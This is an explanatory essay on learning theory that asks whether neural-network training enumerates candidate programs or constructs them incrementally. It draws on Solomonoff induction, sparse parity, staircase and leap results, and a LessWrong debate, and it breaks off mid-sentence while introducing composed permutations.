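# Does gradient descent build programs step by step or search through candidates?

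## Programs, program search and gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. No one specifies how the network should get from input to output, but researchers who analyse small trained networks sometimes find a recognisable algorithm inside. They disagree about how training produces it. Some think training in effect searches a space of candidate programs until it finds one that fits the examples, while others think it builds a program piece by piece, with each piece making the next easier to find.

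### Programs and functions

A function assigns an output to every input but doesn't specify how to compute it. A program is a particular way to compute that output by combining simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs.

A program can add two whole numbers from 0 to 15 using either a lookup table or column addition. Each number takes four bits in binary, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs, and a table with 256 rows can list every sum. The column addition taught at school also works for every pair. It adds the two rightmost digits, writes down the result, carries if necessary and moves left. The step for one column takes three bits (a digit from each number and the carry) and returns two, and four copies of it in a row add the full numbers. The table and the column method give the same output for all 256 pairs, so they compute the same function.

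They are still different programs. For eight-bit numbers, the table needs 65,536 rows, while the column method needs only four more copies of a piece it already has. Filling in 200 rows of the four-bit table gives no information about the other 56, whereas getting the column piece right gives every row. One can also build a table out of small pieces, with a circuit for each row that checks whether the input matches, so the table is strictly speaking a program too, but a very long one. Testing a network on finitely many inputs is not enough by itself to determine which of the two it is running.

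### Enumeration and its cost

Program synthesis means finding a program that meets a specification or fits examples, by any method. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes top-down and bottom-up search. Top-down search grows programs from the rules of a grammar and drops partial programs that provably cannot work. Bottom-up search combines simple programs into more complex ones. Genetic programming mutates and recombines a pool of candidate programs. Other methods sample programs at random or give the whole problem to a constraint solver.

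Specialists call both the top-down and bottom-up methods "enumerative", although both benefit from partial work. For the argument about neural networks, it is more useful to define enumeration more strictly, as generating complete candidate programs and testing each one, learning nothing from a failed candidate except that it failed.

The cost of doing that is easy to work out. A program is a string of bits, and there are $2^L$ strings of length $L$. At a billion tests a second:

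| Program length | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and the last figure is roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a million times faster could search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

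Enumeration nevertheless has a distinguished theoretical history. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol of a sequence when any program at all might have produced it. Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a program whose bits come from coin flips. A given program of length $L$ turns up with probability $2^{-L}$, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Solomonoff induction adds up these weights over all programs $p$ whose output on the computer $U$ begins with the data $x$:

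$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. To predict, compare the total for "the data, then a 0" with the total for "the data, then a 1". After a hundred 1s in a row, the short program that prints 1s forever outweighs nearly everything else, and the prediction is another 1.

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, trace the scheme to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the data and to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. The method has strong guarantees about prediction, but nobody can compute it exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. One can only approximate the sum from below.

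Levin search, which Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s, is the version of program search that can actually be run. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces it with the example of two algorithms that might solve a problem, when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed and stopping when either finishes takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with every program at once. It gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the running time, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits, then checks each output and discards the failures. In practice it works in rounds, doubling the total time with each round, so a program that loops forever uses only its share.

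The price is the factor by which the search runs slower than the best solver. If $A$ is that solver and $T_A(x)$ its time on problem $x$, then the search takes at most

$$T(x)\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x)$$

as Achille and Soatto (2025) put it in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. The factor does not grow with the size of the problem, which is why theorists admire the result. But for a 100-bit solver it is $2^{100}$, the same hopeless number as in the table. Hutter calls the method inapplicable in this form, and it also needs a quick way to check answers.

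Achille and Soatto recall Solomonoff's later observation that experience with earlier problems shortens the description of new solutions, because the searcher can reuse components. Suppose a library of parts shortens a solution's description from 100 bits to 40. At a billion tests a second, the search time falls from 4 × 10¹³ years, when the searcher keeps nothing, to 18 minutes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's practical variants of Levin search, which Hutter mentions, reuse subroutines from simpler problems in this way. Program search can therefore be partly a process of building on earlier solutions.

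### Gradient descent

Training a network starts from random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. In symbols,

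$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of all weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. When the batches are random samples of the data, the procedure is stochastic gradient descent. Many training recipes also shrink all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

In enumeration, a failed candidate shows only that it failed, while a gradient gives a number for every weight, indicating which way to move it to reduce the loss. But these numbers describe the loss only near the current weights. If the loss is flat there, or slopes towards a point where descent gets stuck, the gradient gives no hint that a perfect program lies elsewhere.

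Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but we are interested in what the network computes. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, write this map as $\theta\mapsto f_\theta$ and study it in a small network. The network takes seven yes/no inputs, passes them through two layers of 40 units and gives one yes/no output. There are $2^7=128$ possible inputs, and a function must answer yes or no to each, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of these functions with only about 2,000 weights.

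Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Two settings can also compute the same function in different ways, one working like the table of sums and the other like column addition. The loss is the same for both because it depends only on the outputs. If training tends to produce the algorithm rather than the table when both fit the examples, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as weight decay, the path the weights take, or how much of the weight space each solution occupies.

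### Sparse parity

A problem called sparse parity makes the contrast between searching and building unusually sharp. The input is a row of $n$ random bits, each +1 or −1. Somebody has secretly chosen $k$ of the positions, the set $S$, and the label is the product of the bits there:

$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

The label is therefore +1 when an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner has to work out the rule from labeled inputs. The program is just $k-1$ multiplications in a row, so the only difficulty is finding which bits to multiply.

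With $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 candidate sets, and with $n=30$ and $k=10$ there are 30,045,015. A wrong set agrees with each random example half the time, so forty examples will almost certainly rule out every wrong set, even in the larger case. At a billion candidates a second, a computer can check all thirty million in 0.03 seconds. Enumeration works well at this size but quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. With $n=1000$ and $k=10$ there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, which would take some eight million years to check at the same rate.

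What makes the problem awkward for a step-by-step learner is that a nearly right guess scores no better than a hopeless one. Let the secret set be bits 1, 2 and 3, and let the guess be bits 1, 2 and 4. To see how often guess and label agree, multiply them:

$$(x_1x_2x_4)(x_1x_2x_3)=x_1^2\,x_2^2\,x_3x_4=x_3x_4$$

Each square equals 1, which leaves the product of two independent random bits, and that product is +1 exactly half the time. So the guess is right on half the examples, as is a guess of bits 7, 8 and 9. Dropping the wrong bit does not help, since guessing bits 1 and 2 alone leaves $x_3$, which is also +1 half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the average product of two parities is 1 if their sets of bits are identical and 0 otherwise. The same fact underlies proofs that a learner who sees only noisy averages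 over the data needs on the order of $n^k$ such averages.

In most problems, a partly correct solution does better than chance. If the label were the majority vote of bits 1, 2 and 3, guessing bit 1 alone would be right 75 per cent of the time, and a learner could keep that guess and add to it. Sparse parity allows no such partial progress, at least for a learner that guesses whole sets of bits. A network in training is in a somewhat different position, because its weights vary continuously and it need not commit to any set. Counting the possible sets does not show whether the network's gradient contains usable information about the right bits.

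### What the count rules out

A training run of a million steps visits about $2^{20}$ settings of the weights. If it ends with a program that takes hundreds of bits to write down, it did not find that program by checking all programs of that length one by one, assuming that acceptable programs are rare. If one weight setting in a thousand computed a good solution, about a thousand random draws would find one, however long the program was.

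Ruling out enumeration doesn't show that training builds programs gradually, because a global search can also avoid testing candidates one by one. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, does this for sparse parity. If +1 is written as 0 and −1 as 1, the label records whether the sum of an unknown set of input bits is odd or even. Each example is then a linear equation with $n$ unknowns, one for whether each bit belongs to the set. For $n=50$, slightly more than 50 examples usually suffice, and Gaussian elimination finds the right set out of all $2^{50}$ in roughly 125,000 operations. It doesn't test candidate sets or pass through a series of approximate solutions that predict the labels better and better. But if a few labels are flipped at random, the equations contradict one another and the method fails. Barak and colleagues report a conjecture that the work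 for this noisy problem must grow roughly as a power of $n$ that rises with $k$, the number of bits in the set.

Conjectures of this kind can fail. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. That 1999 conjecture held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. P versus NP remains open, so the lack of a known fast search does not prove that none exists. If P equalled NP, finding the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples would be reasonably quick, because checking that a small circuit fits them is quick.

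The refutation has no practical use in itself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The solvers that engineers use on such logic problems instead derive a new rule when they hit a contradiction, which can exclude many other candidates at once. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that he expects the new algorithm never to beat these solvers. They search globally and learn from failure, so they neither enumerate candidates blindly nor build a program through increasingly accurate drafts.

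## The claim that training builds programs, and what would test it

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, posted on LessWrong in January 2026, Zach Furman argues that deep learning works because it finds simple programs, made of reusable parts, that explain the data. He presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers already hold in some form but few have written down. Solomonoff induction also favours short programs, and Furman thinks the two may reach similar programs by very different routes. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that he expects deep learning to be doing something "closer to constructing programs than enumerating over them", and called this the sharpest difference he expects from Solomonoff induction.

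His most direct evidence comes from trained networks. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, a unit that responds to cars takes its input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, and the network uses the same edge detectors to recognize many different objects. He also cites a small network that learned to do modular addition with trigonometry. These cases show that trained networks can contain programs with shared parts. They don't show the order in which the parts formed, or whether the early ones made the later ones easier to learn. A search that tested whole networks at random could also find one with wheel detectors, though this would be extremely unlikely.

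### The conjecture about paths

Gradient descent uses only local slopes, so Furman needs a reason why following them should lead to good programs. He starts by splitting the loss into the parameter-function map, $\theta\mapsto f_\theta$, and a simple error measure $\ell$ that compares the resulting function with the $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta)=\ell(f_\theta),\qquad \ell(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-g(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

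Methods that do far worse than networks, such as fitting polynomials, use the same error measure, so he expects the explanation to lie mainly in the map. He treats the choice of optimizer as secondary because training works at least tolerably with many of them. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

Suppose a network's outputs could move in a straight line from their starting values to the correct answers. After a fraction $t$ of the way, every error would be $1-t$ times its original size, so the squared-error loss would be $(1-t)^2$ times its original value. The loss would therefore fall the whole way, for any target, including sparse parity. But for sparse parity, small changes to the weights of a typical starting network barely move the outputs toward the correct answers.

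Furman conjectures that the paths the map makes available follow the structure of programs. Programs that share structure would lie near each other, with direct downhill paths between them, and simpler programs would lie on the way to more complex ones. A four-column adder and a five-column adder share nearly all their parts, so one should be easy to reach from the other. A table of sums and column addition share very little and might lie far apart, even though they compute the same function. If the conjecture is right, gradient descent avoids the computation that enumeration requires because it never has to visit most programs. Furman calls the idea "speculative and imprecise".

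To establish construction, a downhill path must also pass through simpler programs that already do some of the job. On a perfectly straight path, every part of the function strengthens together, first to 10 per cent of its full strength, then to 20 per cent. The program is reachable, in the sense that the error can fall steadily all the way from the starting weights, but no part comes before any other.

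Another reader asked whether Furman was really talking about simple functions rather than simple programs, since all networks of one design have the same number of weights and so, as programs, the same length. Furman answered that the program matters because two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different gradients nearby. Training can therefore change them differently.

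### "Synthesis" or "induction"

A reader who had done a PhD in a program synthesis laboratory objected that Furman was using "program synthesis" in almost the opposite of its usual sense, because brute-force search over programs is a valid synthesis technique and the first one their adviser's introductory course covers. They recommended "program induction", the usual machine-learning term for learning programs from data. Furman replied that "induction" suggests predicting sequences and doesn't extend naturally to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. His bigger reason was that "synthesis" better conveys putting a program together, though he said he could be persuaded to change the word.

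The term "synthesis" covers search as well as construction. Solar-Lezama's course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), describe a bottom-up search that constructs all possible programs from a grammar and discards any that duplicate another's outputs on the given inputs. "Induction" doesn't distinguish building from searching either. Solar-Lezama uses "inductive synthesis" for generating a function that matches examples, and Chaudhuri writes of programs "induced" by a combination of symbolic search and gradient-based optimization. Because both words cover both kinds of method, choosing between them doesn't establish how gradient descent works.

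### What "incremental" has to mean

Every step of gradient descent is small, so training always changes the weights incrementally. This holds both for a run that learns one part at a time and for a run that performs at chance for 100,000 steps and then solves the whole task in the next thousand. If "building" meant only that the weights change in small steps, no experiment could count against the claim that training builds programs.

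The substantive claim is that a network acquires the parts of its program in sequence, that the early parts already lower the error when they appear, and that the finished program still contains and uses them. For example, a network might learn to add four-bit numbers by the column method, with a loss that counts each digit of the answer separately. Getting only the rightmost digit right already gives a lower loss than guessing. If the network then learns the carry out of that column, uses it to get the second digit right, and continues leftwards in the same way, it has built its program incrementally.

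Some similar-looking training histories would not count as construction. The network might learn the digits in the same order but compute each one with separate wiring, so that nothing it learned for the first digit helps with the second. Or it might memorise a table of sums, which lowers the error on the training examples, and later drop the table in favour of column addition. The loss can also fall in steps in these cases, so a staircase-shaped loss curve is only weak evidence for construction. Nor does a smooth curve count for much against it, because a network that picks up thousands of small parts at different times would have a smooth curve too.

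### When did a part arrive?

Testing whether training builds a program step by step requires identifying when each part appeared, which is hard because weights are continuous. Furman imagines a path through weight space between two networks, only one of which has a certain subroutine. The network's behaviour changes smoothly along the path, so there is no natural point at which the subroutine appears.

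For example, let the output be $f(x)+c\,g(x)$, where $g$ is the new part and $c$ is its strength, which grows from 0 to 1 during training. At $c=0.01$ the part is there but has little effect, so an experimenter has to choose how strong a part must be to count as built. That threshold can change which of two parts came first. Suppose part A reaches 10 per cent strength at step 1,000 and 50 per cent at step 5,000, while part B reaches 10 per cent at step 3,000 and 50 per cent at step 4,000. Then A was built first by the 10 per cent threshold and B by the 50 per cent threshold.

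If part A has almost finished growing before part B begins, any sensible threshold for counting a part as formed gives the same order. Researchers can therefore establish the order of parts that form in well-separated bursts, even though they can't say exactly when each one formed.

They also need to decide what counts as a part. Weights aren't labeled, and one subroutine may involve many units that also do other work. A natural approach is to identify the parts in the finished network and then look for them in copies of the weights saved earlier in training. But this can miss parts that the network used for a while and then lost, which would be evidence against the claim that early parts survive. Furman hopes that geometry will eventually provide a proper definition of a space of programs inside weight space, but for now each experiment needs its own working definition.

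### Four pictures of training

It is common to set building against searching, but there are at least four distinct pictures of what training does.

For networks, the natural version of literal enumeration is guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the examples and starts again if it fails. When good solutions are rare, guess and check would have to try too many candidates to explain real training, but it is a useful baseline because its behaviour is easy to calculate.

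A weaker claim is that trained networks look like the ones guess and check would have found, whatever route training took. If this is right, and 90 per cent of the weight settings that fit the examples compute one function while 10 per cent compute another, about nine training runs in ten should end with the first function. A reader suggested a version of this to Furman, replacing the coin flips in Solomonoff's scheme with random weights. Furman thought there was a good chance it was "like 80% of the story".

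Under selection, a large network starts with many random units, a few of which may already compute something useful by luck. Training would then strengthen those and weaken the rest. The reader from the synthesis laboratory suggested something close to this, writing that networks start with "a superposition of a vast number of solutions" and can grow or shrink many of them simultaneously. The chance that a useful unit is present at the start depends on the size of the network. Suppose the useful unit reads three particular bits out of 50, and every starting unit reads three bits at random. There are 19,600 possible triples, so a network with 1,000 units has about a 5 per cent chance of containing the right one. With 100,000 units, the chance is over 99 per cent.

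If training builds a program step by step, the later parts need not exist in any recognisable form at the start. They become learnable once the earlier parts are in place.

Several of these can be true together. Enumeration excludes selection and construction, because both use partial success. But any of the three processes can produce an outcome that looks like a random draw. Enumeration does so by definition, and a process that moves in small steps can too. Furman notes that researchers often treat stochastic gradient descent as descent plus noise, similar to Langevin dynamics in physics. Given enough time, an idealised version of this process visits regions of low loss roughly in proportion to their size, even though it moves only in small steps. Selection and construction can also mix, for instance if a network happens to start with a usable edge detector and training then builds a wheel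 detector on top of it.

Random draws and construction should give different results when a good program exists but no downhill path leads to it. Furman's example is a pseudorandom function, a compact program whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A large enough network can implement such a program, so random draws of its weights would occasionally hit it. An ideal Bayesian learner, which considers all weight settings at once, would find it from a modest amount of data. Gradient descent could not find it in a practical length of time, assuming the underlying cryptography is secure. Furman also points out that what a network learns early can shape what it learns later, whereas the order of the examples makes no difference to a Bayesian learner.

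### What each picture predicts

The predictions below follow from the definitions, with guess and check standing in for enumeration.

| Observable | Literal enumeration | Outcome like a random draw | Selection of starting parts | Incremental construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost as the number of candidates grows | Rises in proportion, if the number of solutions stays fixed | No prediction | Larger starting networks needed to contain the right parts | Rises with the sum of the options for each part, if each part lowers the error |
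| Success times across runs | Memoryless, with a spread about equal to the mean | No prediction | Lucky starts succeed early, others late or never | Clustered, if there are several steps of similar difficulty |
| Adding or removing intermediate targets | Adding them gives no speed-up | No prediction about speed | Adding them helps to pick out useful parts but cannot supply missing ones | Adding them speeds learning; removing them slows or stops it |
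| Blocking a part | Excludes programs that use it and leaves the rest untouched | Results match random draws with the same block | Harmful unless the network has spares | Delays or prevents the parts that depend on it |
| Match between final solutions and random draws | Exact | Close | Possible but not required | Possible, but fails where common solutions are unreachable |
| Predictability from the starting weights | None | No prediction for single runs | High, with the useful parts visible in advance | Low for late parts, rising as training goes on |

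Building a program step by step can take far fewer tests than searching through complete candidates. If a program has ten parts with 100 options each, there are $100^{10}=10^{20}$ complete candidates, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. But if each correct part lowers the error by itself, a learner can choose the parts one at a time in at most 1,000 tests.

Training time that rises with the number of candidates doesn't prove that training enumerates them. A learner following a very weak gradient has to average over many examples to detect it. If the signal is $\varepsilon$ times the size of the noise, this takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and the signal may get weaker as the number of candidates grows. One of Furman's readers pointed out that networks learn sparse parity in close to $n^k$ steps, which is also roughly how the number of candidate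 sets grows when $k$ is fixed. The reader attributed this to the gradient containing a little information about the right bits from the beginning.

Success times can help distinguish step-by-step building from search. In guess and check, if each draw succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of having no success after $t$ draws is $(1-p)^t$. A run that has failed a million times is no closer to success than a new one. If a run instead has to complete ten steps in order, each with a memoryless waiting time of the same average length, the standard deviation of the total time is only about a third of its mean, because the long and short waits partly cancel. A single very hard step would hide this difference, since it would take up nearly all the time.

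Intermediate targets give a network partial answers as well as the final one. Symbolic synthesis has a similar distinction between what Solar-Lezama calls programming by example, where the user supplies only inputs and outputs, and programming by demonstration, where the user also supplies a trace of how the output was produced. The reader who raised sparse parity also recalled an experiment, from a paper they could not find, in which a network had to combine $k$ simple judgements about images into a single parity. Trained on the final answer alone, the network stopped learning at around $k=4$, but with a target for each judgement it could learn up to $k=20$. If the recollection is accurate, partial credit matters a great deal, as we would expect if training builds programs step by step, and gradient descent can fail to find a compact program when nothing rewards the parts separately.

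To test whether training builds a program step by step, an experimenter must prevent a part from forming during training and see whether later parts form late or not at all. Removing the part from a finished network shows only that the final program uses it, which would be true however the program arose. In the adder, blocking the first carry should delay learning of the digits to its left if the network reuses carries, but not if each digit has separate wiring. The experimenter must also block an unrelated part of similar size for comparison, because any interference may slow training.

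If the starting weights, the examples and their order are all the same and nothing else is random, training gives the same result every time, so the starting weights trivially predict the result. A better test is to keep the starting weights and reshuffle the examples, or to predict before training which units will matter. A close match between trained networks and random draws would not rule out that the starting weights strongly influence the result. If nine in ten starting points always lead to one function and the tenth always leads to another, the trained networks as a group can match the random draws perfectly even though the starting weights determined the result of every run.

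## Proofs about what gradient descent learns step by step

For simple networks and random inputs, mathematicians can work out what happens when the target contains partial answers. In the main results, the target is a sparse parity (the product of $k$ hidden bits), which is hard to learn, plus shorter products that lead up to it.

### Staircase functions

Any function of bits written as +1 and −1 is a weighted sum of products of those bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied targets whose products grow by one bit at a time:

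$$S_k(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\cdots+x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

The learner doesn't know which input bits play these roles. A function has the staircase property if you can drop some bit from each product of two or more bits that appears in it and get another product that appears. The formal definition also requires that no weight be extremely large or small. The product $x_1x_2\cdots x_k$ on its own lacks the property, because no shorter product appears.

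In their experiment, the inputs had $n=30$ bits and the longest product used ten of them. They trained a five-layer residual network (in which each layer adds its result to its input) on the staircase $S_{10}$, and the error fell almost to zero. The same network, trained with the same settings on the ten-bit product alone, learned nothing useful. They also tracked how strongly each product was present in the network's output. In the staircase run, $x_1$ appeared first, then $x_1x_2$, and so on up to the full ten-bit product.

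If training were enumeration, we would expect the ten-bit product to be easier to learn than the staircase. The product has about 30 million candidate sets, but there are about $1.1\times10^{14}$ staircases, because the order of the bits matters too. The network learned the staircase, which has 3.6 million times as many candidates, and failed on the product. The failure also suggests that no unit computed the ten-bit product at the start, since training could have strengthened such a unit.

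### How one term exposes the next

One can see the mechanism in a single unit that computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is its list of weights and $\sigma$ is a curve. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes the weight on bit $i$ in proportion to the average, over the data, of

$$y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i$$

where $y$ is the label and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. Let the target be $y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. If the weights start near zero, the slope is about the same for every input, so only the average of $y\,x_i$ matters. For bit 1 this average is 1, because $x_1\cdot x_1=1$ and everything else averages to zero. For bit 2 the product is $x_1x_2+x_1+x_1x_3$, which averages to zero. Bit 3 and all the irrelevant bits give zero as well, so only the weight on bit 1 grows.

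Once that weight has grown, the slope depends on $x_1$ and has the form $a+b\,x_1$. The average for bit 2 now includes $b\,x_1\cdot x_1=b$, so bit 2's weight starts to grow too. The average for bit 3 is still zero, and changes only when the unit responds to bits 1 and 2 together, which adds a term $c\,x_1x_2$ to the slope. The average for an irrelevant bit stays zero throughout. In this example, learning $x_1$ makes bit 2 distinguishable from the irrelevant bits.

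The bare product has no such first step. Random starting weights are not exactly zero, so the gradient contains a faint signal from the right bits. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) puts the size of this signal at about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ for a product of $k$ bits. For $k=10$ and $n=30$, that is roughly one part in 4.4 million. By the inverse-square rule for weak signals, detecting it takes about $30^9$, or $2\times10^{13}$, examples, ignoring constants. The time to learn a bare product therefore grows almost as fast as the number of candidate sets.

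The 2021 theorem covers a more artificial network than the one in the experiment. Its units square their inputs, its connections are sparse and random, and the procedure finishes training each layer before starting the next. For this network, Abbe and colleagues proved that the time and the number of examples needed to learn a function with the staircase property grow only polynomially with $n$ and the number of terms. But training one layer at a time ensures that the lower layers come first and stay in place. The experiment is better evidence that the order arises on its own, because it trained all five layers together.

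### Leap

Many targets have only some of the steps of a staircase. The leap measures the largest gap. When the products in the target are put in some order, each one adds a certain number of variables that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest number as small as possible.

The function $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2 because, after $x_1$, the three-bit product introduces $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. A bare $k$-bit parity has leap $k$ because its single product introduces all its variables at once. A new product can reuse variables from any combination of earlier terms, so $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 1, even though it lacks the 2021 staircase property because it contains no three-bit product.

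In one-pass training, where every step uses a fresh example, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary fully connected network needs about

$$n^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\;1)}$$

steps, which is also the number of examples. The table gives this scale for $n=100$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Growth in steps | Scale at $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $n$ | 100 |
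| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $n$ | 100 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ | 4 | $n^3$ | $10^6$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_5+x_1\cdots x_{10}$ | 5 | $n^4$ | $10^8$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_{10}$ | 10 | $n^9$ | $10^{18}$ |

Adding a single halfway term to the ten-bit parity cuts the scale by a factor of ten billion. A missing step therefore doesn't make learning impossible. A gap of two variables is barely harder to learn than a gap of one, but learning quickly becomes infeasible as the gap grows.

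The conjecture also describes how the loss falls during training. The loss drops as the network learns the terms it can reach, and then training slows near a saddle, a point where the gradient is almost zero but some directions still lead downhill. The weights on the next group of variables grow slowly until the network escapes, learns the next term and reaches another saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 300 units, a network trained on $x_1+x_1\cdots x_5+x_1\cdots x_9+x_1\cdots x_{14}$ learned the four terms in that order, after roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps. A long flat stretch in the loss can therefore be a period when a faint signal is building up, and experiments on sparse parity have looked for that build-up directly.

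The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified training procedure that fits one layer after the other. It assumes the number of relevant variables stays fixed as $n$ grows, and it establishes the sequence of saddles only when later leaps are larger than earlier ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of saddle-to-saddle behaviour for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, and calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem.

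### Deeper networks

Newer proofs reach deeper networks, mostly by training one layer at a time. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies targets in which each new product can combine several earlier ones, so its length can double at every step. With eight bits, one such target is a weighted sum of the pairs $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$, $x_5x_6$ and $x_7x_8$, the fours $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and $x_5x_6x_7x_8$, and the product of all eight. A network can learn the pairs in its first layer, multiply them into fours in the second and multiply the fours together in the third. The paper proves that networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, $n$, learn such targets in polynomial time. Constant-depth networks with smooth units and moderate weights cannot approximate the $n$-bit version of this example once $n$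 is large, so no training method would help them.

The proof combines search and construction, because the learner checks every option for the next part but not for the whole target. With 1,024 bits there are $2^{1024}$ possible products, too many to test, and the target contains 1,023 of them. But each layer only has to test products of at most two factors, which can be input bits or products learned earlier, and there are about 2.1 million of these. Training keeps the ones that match the target and passes them to the next layer.

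These targets still contain the intermediate products explicitly. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) studied data in which the intermediate steps are hidden. A label expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into a few more, and so on for $L$ levels, with $m$ alternative expansions for every symbol. The learner gets only the bottom row of symbols and the original label. The paper proves that a deep convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch of its input, can learn the label from about $m^L$ examples. The network's layout has to match the branching of the expansions, but the network isn't given the expansion rules. An earlier conjecture is that shallow networks need $m^{s^L}$ examples, where $s$ is the number of symbols in each expansion. With $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=5$,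 that is $1.8\times10^{19}$ examples, compared with about a thousand for the deep network.

Learning works here because the label is correlated with the symbols just above the bottom row, so the lowest layer can learn something useful before the higher layers learn anything. The proof also needs that layer to avoid fitting misleading patterns and to produce features the next layer can use.

A program can consist of simple nested pieces and still provide no such correlation. The majority vote of three bits has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. A majority of three such majorities has a correlation of 0.25 with any single bit, and after ten levels the correlation is about 0.001. If the pieces are parities instead of majorities, the correlation is zero from the first level. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) proves more generally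 that if the pieces are nonlinear, have yes/no outputs and read separate, independent inputs, the program's correlation with any simple function of the inputs shrinks exponentially with depth.

They used this to derive lower bounds on the computation gradient descent needs in ordinary fully connected networks. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of inputs for pieces like majority, but faster than any polynomial for pieces like parity, which have no correlation with their individual inputs. Targets built from pieces like parity, like pseudorandom functions, have compact programs that gradient descent cannot practically find.

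Networks can learn much more when the training data includes the intermediate answers. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers examples with many labels, some of them simple functions of the input and the rest simple functions of other labels. The network is not given the dependencies between labels. The paper proves that residual networks, again trained layer by layer, learn all the labels in polynomial time, even when the hierarchy is very deep. Any circuit of reasonable size can serve as the hierarchy, so a network can learn any such circuit if every example includes the values of the circuit's internal steps. This includes cryptographic functions, which networks probably can't learn from the final answer alone.

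### Statistical queries and composed permutations

Lower bounds for gradient descent usually rely on a simplified learner, called a statistical query (SQ) learner, that never handles individual examples. It chooses a quantity, such as $y\,x_3$, and receives its average over the data with an error of up to some tolerance $\tau$. An average over $m$ examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt m$, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large amount of data. Theorists use SQ learners to stand in for gradient descent because a gradient is also an average over examples.

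Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, used this model on a task closer to multi-step reasoning. A permutation rearranges $N$ items. The input contains $k$ permutations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ and a starting item $x$. The learner must alternate between these and $k$ fixed permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ that never appear in the input:

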